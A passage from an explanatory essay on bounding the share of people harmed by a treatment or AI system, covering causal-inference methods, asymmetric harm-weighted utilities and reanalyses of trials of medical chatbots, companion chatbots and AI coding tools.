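*The Promises of Multiple Experiments* applies the method to ten trials of chemotherapy for colon cancer, with 9,102 patients in total. Among patients who would have survived for five years without chemotherapy, an estimated 5% would have died with it. The 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to 15%, so the trials do not establish that chemotherapy killed anyone who would otherwise have survived. For cancer returning within three years, the corresponding estimate is 10%, with an interval from about 1% to 20%, which is evidence against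 monotonicity if the key assumption holds. The ten trials passed the statistical check for both outcomes, but the estimates are imprecise even with this many patients.

### One study with a suitable covariate

Few AI products have ten comparable trials. *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* (Shahn and Madigan, 2025) shows that groups within one study can replace separate studies. In the tutoring example, the two equations could come from older and younger students in a single trial. The analyst needs a covariate, such as age, that predicts whether a student would pass without the system but, among students with the same result without it, does not predict whether they would pass with it.

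Analysts can choose the covariate, which is an advantage because they have little control over how existing trials differ. But Shahn and Madigan argue that a covariate will rarely meet the condition exactly. Suppose students fail alone because they have a weak background or get distracted, and the tutoring system only prevents distraction. A student with a strong background who fails alone must have been distracted, so the system will help. A student with a weak background who fails alone may well fail with the system too. Background therefore predicts who passes with the system, even among students who would fail alone.

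They describe an exception. Income might predict who attends a medical appointment only because poorer patients cannot afford transport. A free travel pass would remove that obstacle, so income would no longer predict attendance.

Shahn and Madigan tested the method on a large American experiment that sent people letters urging them to vote. The letters raised turnout on average, but they may also have put some people off voting. Shahn and Madigan divided people by sex, age or past voting and estimated the chance that someone who would have voted anyway would still vote after receiving a letter. Every estimate was above 100%, which is impossible and suggests that none of these covariates met the condition.

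They then adjusted for how likely each person was to vote, based on past voting, household size and local turnout. The new estimate was exactly 100%, meaning the letters put nobody off voting. But the usual methods for calculating a margin of error do not work at 100%, the highest possible value, so the result cannot rule out that a small share of people were harmed.

Estimates can be imprecise even when the assumptions hold. In Shahn and Madigan's simulation of 10,000 people, among those who would do well without the treatment, the estimated chance of doing well with it had a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. They recommend a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation while allowing the risk of harm to differ between groups by various amounts. This matters because, in the tutoring example, a difference of ten points between the two trials turned a true figure of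 12% into an estimate of 7%.

### Repeated use by the same person

In a crossover trial, each participant uses the system for one period and the comparison for another, in random order. The two outcomes still come from different times, so researchers must assume that the person has not changed in between, apart from random variation.

Random variation in a person's outcomes can look like harm. Suppose a chatbot raises everybody's weekly mood score by 1 point, but each person's score also varies randomly from week to week with a standard deviation of 5 points. If researchers compare one week with the chatbot to one week without it, 44% of people will score lower with it, even though it benefits everyone.

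Stephen Senn has long argued that researchers need to repeat the comparison before they can say that people respond differently. In *Mastering Variation* (2016), he explains how observing each person for several periods on each treatment can separate lasting differences in response from random variation. In the mood example, people who scored lower with the chatbot the first time would be as likely as everyone else to score lower the second time (44%). Suppose instead that the chatbot raises the scores of half of all users by 11 points and lowers those of the other half by 9. The average gain is again 1 point, and 48% of people would score lower in the first comparison. But about 85% of those people would score lower again in the second, so repeating the comparison clearly separates two cases that the first comparison hardly distinguishes.

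Repeated trials with the same users can show how many of them usually do worse with the system, but not whether a given week would have gone better without it.

A crossover trial works best for treatments whose effects wear off quickly, but many effects of AI systems last. A student who learns algebra from a chatbot still knows it in the next period, without the chatbot. Someone who has become attached to a companion chatbot may feel lonelier without it than if they had never used it, which would make the chatbot look beneficial. A programmer who has come to depend on an assistant may work more slowly without it than they did before using it. A break between periods may reduce such carryover, but it cannot restore the person to their original state. Some effects also appear late, as in the trial that asked people to give up ChatGPT, and by then a crossover trial might have moved on to the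 next period.

#### METR's trial with developers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used a related design in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer on average when AI was allowed, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Their own reports would therefore have been poor evidence of who was harmed.

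METR's trial randomized tasks within each developer, so it can estimate an average effect for each one. But each developer did only about 15 tasks, which makes these estimates very imprecise. If a developer's task times typically differ from their usual time by a factor of two, comparing eight tasks with AI to seven without gives a margin of error of about a factor of two in either direction. A developer slowed 19% by AI would be hard to distinguish from one who was sped up.

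The effect on a single task remains unobservable, because a developer who has fixed a bug with AI cannot fix it again without remembering the solution. Learning could also carry over between tasks, for example if developers became better at using the tools during the study.

Another problem is that as people come to rely on an AI system, it becomes harder to observe them without it. In February 2026, METR reported that its new estimates pointed towards a speed-up, but that it considered them unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks from the study to avoid doing them without AI. If AI helped most on these tasks, the study would underestimate its benefits and could overstate the share of developers it slowed down.

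### Simulated patients and users

A simulator can run the same patient twice, once with each treatment, so researchers can count how often the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) shows that this count can depend on parts of the simulator that no real data have confirmed.

In their example, each of two treatments leads to one of three health states with equal probability. All patients then receive the same care, and half of those in each state have a bad outcome. Two simulators can agree on all of these figures but pair the outcomes differently:

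- In one, half of the patients would have a bad outcome in every state and the other half in none. Switching treatment makes no difference to anyone, so the share harmed is zero.
- In the other, the two treatments always lead a patient to different states, and every patient would do well in some states and badly in others. Switching treatment harms a third of patients.

Comparing the simulators' predictions with a real trial could not show which one is right, because they make the same predictions for each treatment.

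The example also shows that knowing the intermediate steps can narrow the range. With only the final outcomes, the share harmed could be as high as 50%. Knowing the three states lowers this limit to a third, but Qi and Xiong need two assumptions to get there. A patient's response to care must be unrelated to which states the treatments would lead to, and a patient in a given state must respond the same way whichever treatment came first. Lasting differences between patients could easily violate the first assumption. Qi and Xiong let the analyst specify how far each assumption might be wrong. In this example, the upper limit rises by half the total departure from the assumptions, returning to 50% when that total reaches a third. The size of a departure generally can't be learned from observational data.

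Two public simulators, EpiCare and one for sepsis, showed little sign that the stages depended on each other. The full method gave no tighter range there than a simpler calculation.

The same difficulty would arise if a developer used a language model to play lonely users with and without a companion chatbot. Suppose every simulated user has a 50% chance of feeling better in each condition. If the developer draws new random numbers for the second run, 25% of users will appear to be harmed. If both runs use the same random numbers in the same way, that share may be zero. Both versions match a real trial in which half of the users in each group feel better, so the estimated share harmed would depend on the developer's choice of random numbers. Rerunning an AI model on the same prompt avoids part of this problem because developers can reset the model to its earlier state, which they cannot do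 with a person.

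## Whether decisions that weigh harm more than benefit are consistent

The share harmed matters to a decision only if the decision maker gives harm and benefit different weights. For a yes/no outcome, suppose a system earns one point for each person it helps and loses w points for each person it harms. The share helped equals the average effect plus the share harmed, so the score per person is:

score = average effect − (w − 1) × share harmed

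When w is 1, the share harmed drops out and only the average effect is left. When w is greater than 1, the decision maker has an asymmetric utility, and the score falls as the share harmed rises. For the treatment that raises recovery from 21% to 49%, the scores per 100 patients, compared with treating nobody, are:

| Weight on harm, w | Nobody harmed | 10.5% harmed | 21% harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
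| 1 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 2 | 28 | 17.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 28 | 7 | −14 |
| 4 | 28 | −3.5 | −35 |

A doctor who gives harm twice the weight of benefit would treat these patients no matter what share of them the treatment harms. Uncertainty about that share can change the decision only if the doctor gives one case of harm more weight than 2⅓ cases of benefit (49 divided by 21).

A smaller weight on harm is enough when the average effect is close to zero. In the half-and-half A/B test, with any extra weight on harm, switching from A to B and switching back both score zero or less, so the company would have no reason to leave whichever version it already had.

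### Choosing by the worst case

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, work out how to choose treatments with such a utility, motivated by the principle "do no harm". Their utility for treating someone includes a gain if the treatment helps that person and a loss if it harms them, minus a cost that is the same for everyone. Making the loss larger than the gain makes the doctor more reluctant to treat. Making the gain larger makes the doctor more willing, which would suit someone who thinks it worse to withhold a helpful treatment than to give a harmful one.

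Since nobody knows the share harmed, Ben-Michael and colleagues look for the decision with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how far a decision falls short of the one a doctor would make who knew the share harmed in each group of patients. Suppose that harm counts three times as much as benefit and treatment costs nothing. In the recovery example, treating falls short by 14 points per 100 patients if the share harmed is 21%, and withholding treatment falls short by 28 points if the treatment harms nobody. Treating has the smaller worst case, so the doctor should treat. In this setting, the method always gives the same answer as assuming that the share harmed is at the midpoint of its range.

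A doctor could instead minimize the worst-case loss relative to a fixed policy, such as treating nobody or treating everybody. The choice of comparison affects the decision:

| Comparison | Treat the patients in the example if one case of harm counts as |
|---|---|
| Treating nobody | at most 2⅓ cases of benefit |
| The best decision given the share harmed | at most 3⅔ cases of benefit |
| Treating everybody | any number of cases of benefit |

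Ben-Michael and colleagues applied these methods to right heart catheterization, an invasive diagnostic procedure. The recommended rules varied substantially with the weights and the comparison. They also found a trade-off between limiting the largest share of patients a rule might harm and limiting the largest share it might fail to save.

### A choice between two guns

Christy and Kowalski (2024), in *Starting Small*, also use a utility function that puts safety before efficacy. They reanalysed a clinical trial with a promising efficacy estimate, and their analysis suggested safety as one reason for the mixed results of later trials.

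Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, argue that a utility of this kind can favour the more dangerous of two options. They imagine two games of Russian roulette, one with a 1/6 chance of death and the other with a 1/7 chance. Anyone forced to play would choose the second. But suppose the first game is the starting point, and the results of the two games are independent. For every 42 players, switching to the safer gun would have these effects:

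| Effect of switching | Players out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Survive either way | 30 |
| Die either way | 1 |
| Saved by switching | 6 |
| Killed by switching | 5 |

Per 42 players, switching guns saves six lives and causes five deaths, a net gain of one life if the two count equally. If harm counts double, so that each death caused by the switch scores −1 and each life saved scores +½, the total is 3 − 5 = −2, or −1/21 per player. Under this weighting, the player should keep the more dangerous gun.

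Under the same assumptions, someone with a six-chamber gun would refuse any replacement with fewer than 11 chambers. They would accept a 12-chamber gun if offered it directly, but would refuse to reach 12 by adding one chamber at a time. A developer that applied this rule to each small update could likewise reject a series of improvements that it would have accepted as a single release.

Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast the guns with a snakebite. Suppose the bite kills one person in six, and an antidote always cures it but kills one person in seven through an allergic reaction. The numbers are the same as for the guns, but it is easier to understand a doctor who hesitates. The antidote would kill some people who would have survived the bite, and whether someone has the allergy is settled before the doctor decides.

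#### Random potential outcomes

Their remedy is to treat each potential outcome as random, much as Dawid does when he denies that an option not taken has a definite result. Before anyone pulls a trigger, a player has a 5/6 chance of surviving with one gun and a 6/7 chance with the other. Switching to the second gun raises every player's chance by 1/42 and harms nobody. With benefits counted at half weight, the score is +1/84, so the player should switch.

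The original calculation would also give +1/84 if everyone who would survive with the first gun would survive with the second. The paradox therefore depends on how the outcomes with the two guns pair up. Switching has a negative score only if it kills more than one player in 42.

An earlier blog exchange, *a counterexample to the potential outcomes model for causal inference* (2021), contains a similar case. Vickers imagines that everyone has two coins to throw and is executed if either lands heads. Taking away one coin lowers the risk of death from 75% to 50%, but Vickers denies that people divide into hidden types who would or would not respond. The share of people harmed by the change depends on how the throws in the two cases are related, and nothing about the people themselves determines that. If the remaining coin would land the same way in both cases, nobody is harmed. If the two cases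 involve fresh throws, 12.5% of people would survive with two coins and die with one.

Defining harm as a fall in a person's own chances works well for guns and coins, where everyone faces the same known chances, but users of an AI system differ in ways that researchers may not have recorded. In the earlier coding example, the assistant lowered experts' chances of finishing a task, but a trial that did not record experience would show no effect, so researchers using this definition still would not know how many people had been harmed.

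### A cycle of treatments

Sawant and Stensrud raise a problem that appears even when harm and benefit count equally. It affects outcomes with more than two levels, if the decision maker counts how many people are better or worse off but ignores by how much. They invent three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not become active disease:

| Outcome, from worst to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
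|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1/6 | | |
| Tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics | | 1/2 | |
| Tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics | | | 5/6 |
| Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | | |
| Cured, with some side effects | | 1/2 | |
| Cured, without side effects | | | 1/6 |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients and harm the rest. Compared with strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics also help between 1/2 and 2/3 and harm the rest. A doctor who accepts any switch that helps at least as many people as it harms would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then from strong to weak. But weak antibiotics harm between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients compared with no treatment, so the doctor would then stop treating and could begin the cycle again. The cycle occurs regardless of how each patient's outcomes under the three options are related.

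The cycle arises because the count gives every improvement the same weight, so avoiding death counts as much as avoiding side effects. With yes/no outcomes and equal weights, no such cycle can arise, because the share helped minus the share harmed equals the average effect.

Giving harm more than twice the weight of benefit would also end this cycle, because neither switch to antibiotics would then be acceptable. But patients would then go untreated, and no treatment is the only option under which anyone dies within the year.

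Sawant and Stensrud recommend giving each outcome a numerical value and comparing averages. Once the values are fixed, the averages always produce a consistent ranking, but the ranking depends heavily on the values:

| Values from worst outcome to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
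| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

All three scales put the outcomes in the same order, yet strong antibiotics rank first on the second scale and last on the third. Deciding by averages removes the cycle, but someone still has to judge how much worse one outcome is than another.

### The axiomatic reply

Koch and colleagues defend asymmetric utilities against the charge of incoherence. They use four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out for choices between uncertain prospects:

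- Completeness: the decision maker can compare any two prospects.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers the first prospect to the second, and the second to the third, prefers the first to the third.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if one prospect is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and worst is better than the second, and another mixture is worse.

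In standard theory, these axioms apply to what actually happens, such as whether the player survives. Koch and colleagues apply them to the option chosen together with all its potential outcomes. Surviving with the safer gun then counts as two different results, depending on whether the player would have died with the other gun. They prove that preferences over these fuller descriptions satisfy all four axioms exactly when the decision maker maximizes the expected value of a utility function that may depend on counterfactual outcomes.

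On this account, the preferences in the tuberculosis cycle are consistent. Strong antibiotics chosen over no treatment are a different prospect from strong antibiotics chosen over weak ones. The preferences appear cyclic when the options are described only by their realized outcomes, which leaves out the alternatives.

A doctor who has to choose one of the three options still needs a single ranking. Koch and colleagues suggest evaluating every option against the full list, which always gives a transitive ranking. Suppose the outcomes of the three options are independent, and the doctor scores each option by the expected number of alternatives it beats for a patient. Giving no treatment scores 1.11, strong antibiotics 1.00 and weak antibiotics 0.89, so the doctor would not treat. But if weak antibiotics were withdrawn, strong antibiotics would beat giving no treatment for 58% of patients,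 and the doctor would prescribe them. This method removes the cycle, but it makes the choice between two options depend on whether a third is on the list.

The proof shows that asymmetric utilities can satisfy the axioms if outcomes are described in more detail. But enough detail can make many odd preferences consistent, so a player who keeps the more dangerous gun may satisfy every axiom and still be making a bad choice.

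#### The same numbers in a bail hearing

Koch and colleagues accept that the recommendation looks absurd for the guns, but argue that it can be reasonable in other cases. They imagine a judge who must either release an arrestee or require cash bail, which may lead to detention before trial. In their example, 5/6 of arrestees would avoid rearrest if released, and 6/7 would under cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of about 14% of arrestees and causes the rearrest of about 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm by coercion than to fail to prevent a crime might choose release, even though bail leads to fewer rearrests.

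In *The Application Matters*, a blog post replying to this argument, Mikhaeil accepts that the roulette example may mislead because people do not hold such utilities in the setting it describes.

The bail example does not show that a judge needs a counterfactual utility. Bail reduces the rearrest rate by 1/42, or about 2.4 percentage points. If the judge treated coercion as a fixed harm that outweighs this reduction, ordinary expected utility would also favour release. This may describe the objection to bail better, since detention burdens people whether or not it changes their chance of rearrest.

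There is better evidence that people care about outcomes they missed. Koch and colleagues discuss experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. Most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, although the second choice only divides both chances in the first by four. No fixed values for the two sums can explain both preferences, but a utility that includes regret can. Such utilities are therefore useful for describing behaviour, though people may also regret sensible decisions.

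#### Objections to random potential outcomes

Koch and colleagues also criticize Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy. Their axioms apply whether potential outcomes are fixed or random, so they do not think the change is necessary. They add three objections:

- The remedy is ambiguous. A utility defined for survival and death does not determine how to score a 5/6 chance of survival. One natural extension favours the safer gun, while another multiplies the chances together and gives −1/21 again.
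- When there are two options, under mild conditions, the remedy makes the same recommendation as some utility that ignores counterfactual outcomes. In the roulette example, it simply chooses the gun with the better survival rate, so the extra weight on harm has no effect.
- The remedy can violate the independence axiom.

For the last objection, the remedy is written as a rule that gives treatment half a point if it raises the average chance of survival and nothing otherwise. If treatment would kill everyone in a population, it scores zero. Suppose we replace 40% of these people with patients whom the treatment would save. Survival is still lower with treatment (40%) than without it (60%), so treatment still scores zero, even though it now saves 40% of the population and independence requires its score to rise.

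These objections apply to the remedy as a general theory of choice and do not weaken the roulette example, in which giving harm double weight raises every player's risk of death.

### Utilities that a trial can evaluate

A consistent utility is of limited use if no data can show which option it favours. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) establish when a trial can show this. They call a utility additive if it is a sum with one term for each potential outcome, where each term depends only on that outcome and possibly on the option chosen. The sum may also include a term that depends on all the potential outcomes together, provided it is the same whichever option is chosen, because it then cancels when options are compared.

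A trial shows the distribution of each potential outcome separately, which is enough to compare options under an additive utility. Koch and Imai prove that, without further assumptions, no other kind of utility allows these comparisons in every possible population. A utility that counts harm double is not additive, because harm depends on two potential outcomes together.

With only two options, every additive utility ranks decisions in the same way as some utility that depends only on realized outcomes. If extra weight on harm can lead to a different decision about offering a chatbot than any utility of that kind would, the trial may therefore not settle which option is better. Monotonicity is an exception for yes/no outcomes because it makes every utility additive, but it assumes that the system harms nobody.

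With three or more options, additive utilities can account for regret in a way that ordinary averages cannot. Koch and Imai describe a judge who can release an arrestee, impose supervision or order detention, and who regrets being harsher than necessary. Suppose 80% of arrestees would avoid rearrest if released, 90% under supervision and 100% in detention. A rearrest subtracts 10 points. Supervision subtracts half a point if release would have been enough, and detention subtracts one point for each milder option that would have been enough.

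| Decision | Loss from rearrests | Loss from unnecessary harshness | Total per arrestee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Supervision | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Detention | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Three success rates are enough to determine that the judge should choose supervision. Adding a fixed loss for each decision could not reproduce these rankings in every population, because the loss from harshness depends on how many people would do well under the milder options. The trial would not be enough if the judge also wanted to penalize each crime that followed release but would not have happened under supervision, because that penalty depends on two potential outcomes of the same arrestee.

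### Training a system to limit harm

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) adds an extra penalty for harm to reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. The penalty is subtracted from the reward and is proportional to the estimated share of people who would do worse than under a reference action. To estimate that share, the analyst must assume how the potential outcomes are related, and Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations.

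In a test of the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, a policy trained only to improve outcomes had an average outcome score of 6.06 and an estimated harm rate of 27%. Policies trained with the penalty had harm rates between 6.5% and 13%, but their outcome scores were 6% to 19% lower.

These harm rates are model estimates. The reported harm rate for the policy without the penalty is identical at correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1, although the method's formula generally gives a different rate for each correlation. This makes it hard to tell how much of the apparent reduction depends on the assumed correlation.

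### Who should set the weight

Koch and colleagues believe that statisticians should identify the best decision for a given utility and leave the choice of utility to decision makers. Gelman partly disagrees in *Survey Statistics*. He accepts that counterfactual utilities can make sense psychologically, but not as a standard for institutional decisions.

The roulette example supports Gelman's position when the people affected all want the same thing. Every player would choose the safer gun, but an institution that counted harm double would overrule them all and raise each player's risk of death from 1/7 to 1/6. The bail example is different because the interests of arrestees and the public conflict, and no calculation can determine how a judge should weigh liberty against safety.

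One could defend the extra weight on grounds of responsibility, but only when one of the options counts as doing nothing. A company that releases a chatbot causes any harm that follows, while it may bear less blame for the loneliness of people it never reached. But a company that replaces one chatbot with another is responsible for its users under either version, so giving extra weight to the harm caused by switching mainly favours the version that came first.

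## How wide the range is in trials of AI assistants

Giving extra weight to harm can guide a decision only when the evidence usefully limits the share of users harmed. In trials of AI assistants, the range of possible values for that share is sometimes less than ten percentage points wide and sometimes runs from almost nobody to everybody, depending mainly on how the researchers measured the outcome. None of the research teams below reported such a range, so the ranges in this section were calculated from their published results, using the bounds for yes/no outcomes and for scores.

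### Medical decisions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical situations, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They randomly assigned each person to use a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever method they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website. Participants named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Most people responded to two situations, which gave 600 answers for each model and 600 for the comparison group.

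Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using them did so in at most 34.5%. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* gives the comparison group's rate as 47%, and Bean and colleagues report that the odds of success were 1.76 times higher in that group than among all the people using models. The two figures together give the success rate with a model:

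- odds in the comparison group: 0.47 / 0.53 = 0.887
- odds with a model: 0.887 / 1.76 = 0.504
- success rate with a model: 0.504 / 1.504 = 33.5%

The lower end of the range for the share harmed is 47% − 33.5% = 13.5%. The upper end is the smaller of 47% and 66.5%, so the range is 13.5% to 47%. These are shares of cases rather than of people, because most participants answered twice. Allowing for sampling error, the lower end is between about 9% and 18%, and this interval would be slightly wider if a person's two answers tend to succeed or fail together.

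This trial therefore shows that using a model stopped some people from naming a condition they would otherwise have named. On the study's web page, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". That is true on average for this task, but the models could also have helped people name a condition they would otherwise have missed in anywhere from 0 to 33.5% of cases.

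The second outcome was whether participants chose the right course of action. They did so in 43% of cases overall, and the users of each model did about as well as the comparison group. If the rate was 43% both with and without a model, the share harmed is between 0 and 43%. As in the half-and-half test, finding no average effect is not evidence that nobody was harmed.

An analyst could narrow the range by using the medical situation as a covariate. Bean and colleagues plot the success rate for each of the ten situations and have published their data. The range would narrow most if some situations were easy for nearly everyone and others hard for nearly everyone.

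When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. Comparing that rate with the human comparison group's 47% puts the share of users harmed between 0 and 39%. Because this range includes zero, the simulation would have missed the harm that the trial with real people proves.

The results apply to models from 2024 and to conversations in which the model worked. Bean and colleagues replaced 98 participants because a model failed to respond, so the range leaves out any harm from technical failures.

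### Deterioration after personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether talking to GPT-4o about a personal problem affects well-being. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems. They randomly divided 2,302 people into nine groups. Eight groups spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships, with the model's instructions varying between groups. The ninth talked to the same model about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about three quarters of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, but their well-being had not improved relative to the hobbies group.

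Luettgau and colleagues recognized that this average could hide harm to individuals, so they counted people who got worse on short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety. People counted as worse if their scores moved into the clinical range or rose by at least two points. Roughly 6% to 8% of each group got worse, and the rates were very similar with and without advice.

These counts are still group averages, so they don't show how many people the advice harmed. If the rate of deterioration is the same in both conditions, the share of people harmed could be anywhere from zero to that rate, which is at most 8%.

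The range is narrow enough to be useful but has two limitations. The hobbies group had only 256 people, so the difference between the two deterioration rates has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The outcome also covers only one kind of harm. Someone whose depression would have lifted after a chat about hobbies but stayed the same after advice is worse off, yet does not count as having deteriorated.

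The limit is even lower for harm from replies that look harmful. The researchers used a second model to screen GPT-4o's replies and replace any that did. Without this filter, 22 participants, or about 1%, would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. If the filter caught all such replies, they could have harmed at most that 1%.

### Loneliness and well-being scores

The limits are much weaker for scores. In the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues, loneliness fell by 0.099 standard deviations more among the 306 people assigned to two weeks without AI than among the 319 assigned to one day. The standard deviation is that of loneliness scores at the start of the trial.

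An exact range would require the distribution of loneliness scores in each group, and the paper's main results give only the standardized difference. If scores follow bell curves with equal spreads, the smallest possible share of people whom AI use made lonelier is:

2Φ(0.099 / 2) − 1 = 3.9%

The largest possible share is 100%. Giving up AI could also have made some people lonelier, and their share is between 0 and 96%, as calculated earlier for an average gain of this size.

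Even the 3.9% is uncertain. If the test was two-sided, the p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval for the average effect of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations, which puts the smallest possible share harmed between about 0.4% and 7%.

Dropout adds to the uncertainty. By the final survey of the two-week period, 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group had left the study. Zhao and colleagues assumed that recorded information accounts for any link between dropping out and loneliness, and a check that reweighted the remaining participants gave similar results. But reweighting cannot correct for unrecorded differences. If the people who left the one-day group were about 0.4 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, and dropouts from the two-week group were typical, the effect would disappear (0.26 × 0.4 ≈ 0.10), and the trial would no longer prove that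 AI use made anyone lonelier.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the two groups. The paper reports the results of these tests but not each group's average scores or spreads, so a range can't be computed from the published results. It could be computed from the study's data, which are public.

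The null result is also imprecise. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the margin of error for a difference in average scores is about 0.32 standard deviations, three times the effect that Zhao and colleagues found. Even with a perfectly precise null result, we would know little about the share harmed. If the two groups' loneliness scores followed identical bell curves, the range would be 0 to 100%.

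The averages for one outcome in the Replika trial do put a minimum on the share of people affected. Participants rated how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to on a scale from 1 to 5. After a week, the average was 1.95 in the chatbot group and 1.46 in the word-game group. No one's rating can differ by more than 4 points between the two conditions, so, leaving sampling error aside, the chatbot must have raised the rating of at least 12% of people (0.49 / 4). The difference was gone by the end of the trial. It is also unclear whether the increase was harmful, since people who want company more may feel deprived of it or may be more willing to seek it out.

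In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, which MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 participants, everyone used ChatGPT. The groups differed only in whether they used text or one of two voices, and in what they talked about. Loneliness fell slightly, but as Guingrich and Graziano point out, it might have fallen without the chatbot. Because every group used ChatGPT, the trial puts no limits on the share of people whom the chatbot made lonelier. With the distribution of loneliness scores for voice and for text, an analyst could calculate a range for the share who would be lonelier with voice than with text.

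People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end. But participants chose how long to chat beyond a daily minimum of five minutes, so loneliness may have led to longer conversations.

### Subgroups

Average effects within subgroups defined by covariates can prove harm that the overall average does not show, as they did for the French job seekers. The evidence is stronger if researchers named the subgroup in advance, because anyone who compares enough subgroups will find one that does worse by chance.

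Guingrich and Graziano hypothesized in advance that Replika would have more impact on psychologically vulnerable people. They used five measures taken on the first day, including loneliness and self-esteem, to sort the chatbot group into 31 more vulnerable people and 47 less vulnerable ones. The two subgroups reported similar impacts on their social lives.

This result neither proves nor rules out harm to vulnerable users. The test compared vulnerable users with other users, whereas a subgroup average effect compares vulnerable people who used Replika with vulnerable people who played word games. The measure also gave users who called the chatbot very harmful the same score as users who called it very helpful.

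Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer (p = 0.021), while daily time spent with AI made no difference. They had balanced the two groups on both characteristics before the trial, which suggests that they did not choose these characteristics after seeing the results, but the paper does not describe this comparison as preregistered. Doubling the p-value to allow for two tests gives 0.042, which is only modest evidence.

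The finding barely changes the range. If the published coefficient of 0.109 is the change in the effect for each standard deviation of account age, and account age follows a bell curve, the smallest possible share made lonelier by AI use would rise from 3.9% to 4.4%. The smallest possible share made lonelier by giving up AI would rise from zero to 0.4%. The 0.4% comes entirely from extending a straight line to the newest users, among whom giving up AI would increase loneliness if the line held. Zhao and colleagues did not report a separate effect for those users, so this is not proof of harm.

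Some other differences in these trials depend on what happened after people started using the chatbot. Replika users who saw it as more humanlike reported more positive effects on their relationships. In the advice trial, people who followed the model's advice had better well-being at the follow-up than those who did not, but this was equally true in the hobbies group. Neither characteristic can serve as a covariate for the bounds, because the conversations may have affected who saw the chatbot as humanlike or followed its advice.

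### What the assistant replaced

Each of the five trials uses a different comparison: people's usual ways of looking up symptoms, a chat about hobbies, two weeks without AI, word games, or other versions of the same chatbot. In his 2026 essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin argues that this choice can determine whether a chatbot looks harmful or beneficial. To learn how chatbots affect society, he says, researchers should compare them with whatever people would otherwise be doing.

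Tappin's main mental health example is Therabot, a chatbot that experts trained to treat depression, anxiety and eating disorders. In a four-week trial, people with clinical-level symptoms improved more with Therabot than people on a waiting list for it. Critics objected that being on a waiting list can itself make symptoms worse, so Therabot might have looked less effective compared with another treatment, or with people who were neither treated nor waiting for treatment. Tappin adds that for some patients, the real alternative may be months of waiting.

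A weak comparison also affects the range for the share harmed. Tappin does not give recovery rates for the Therabot trial, which a range would require, but invented figures show the problem. Suppose half of patients recover with a chatbot:

| Comparison | Recover with the comparison | Average effect of the chatbot | Possible share harmed by the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 30% | +20 points | 0% to 30% |
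| No treatment and no list | 40% | +10 points | 0% to 40% |
| Human therapist | 55% | −5 points | 5% to 50% |

Few people recover on the waiting list, so comparing an assistant with it makes the average effect look best and gives the lowest upper limit on the share harmed. A developer could therefore report a reassuring range just by comparing its assistant with a poor alternative.

In research on loneliness, too, the measured effect of AI depends on what it is compared with. Tappin describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount after talking to GPT-3 or a stranger, and did not fall in the other two groups. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that two weeks without AI reduced loneliness. Some of their participants asked family,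 friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. A user could be less lonely after chatting with an AI than after watching YouTube, but lonelier than after phoning a friend.

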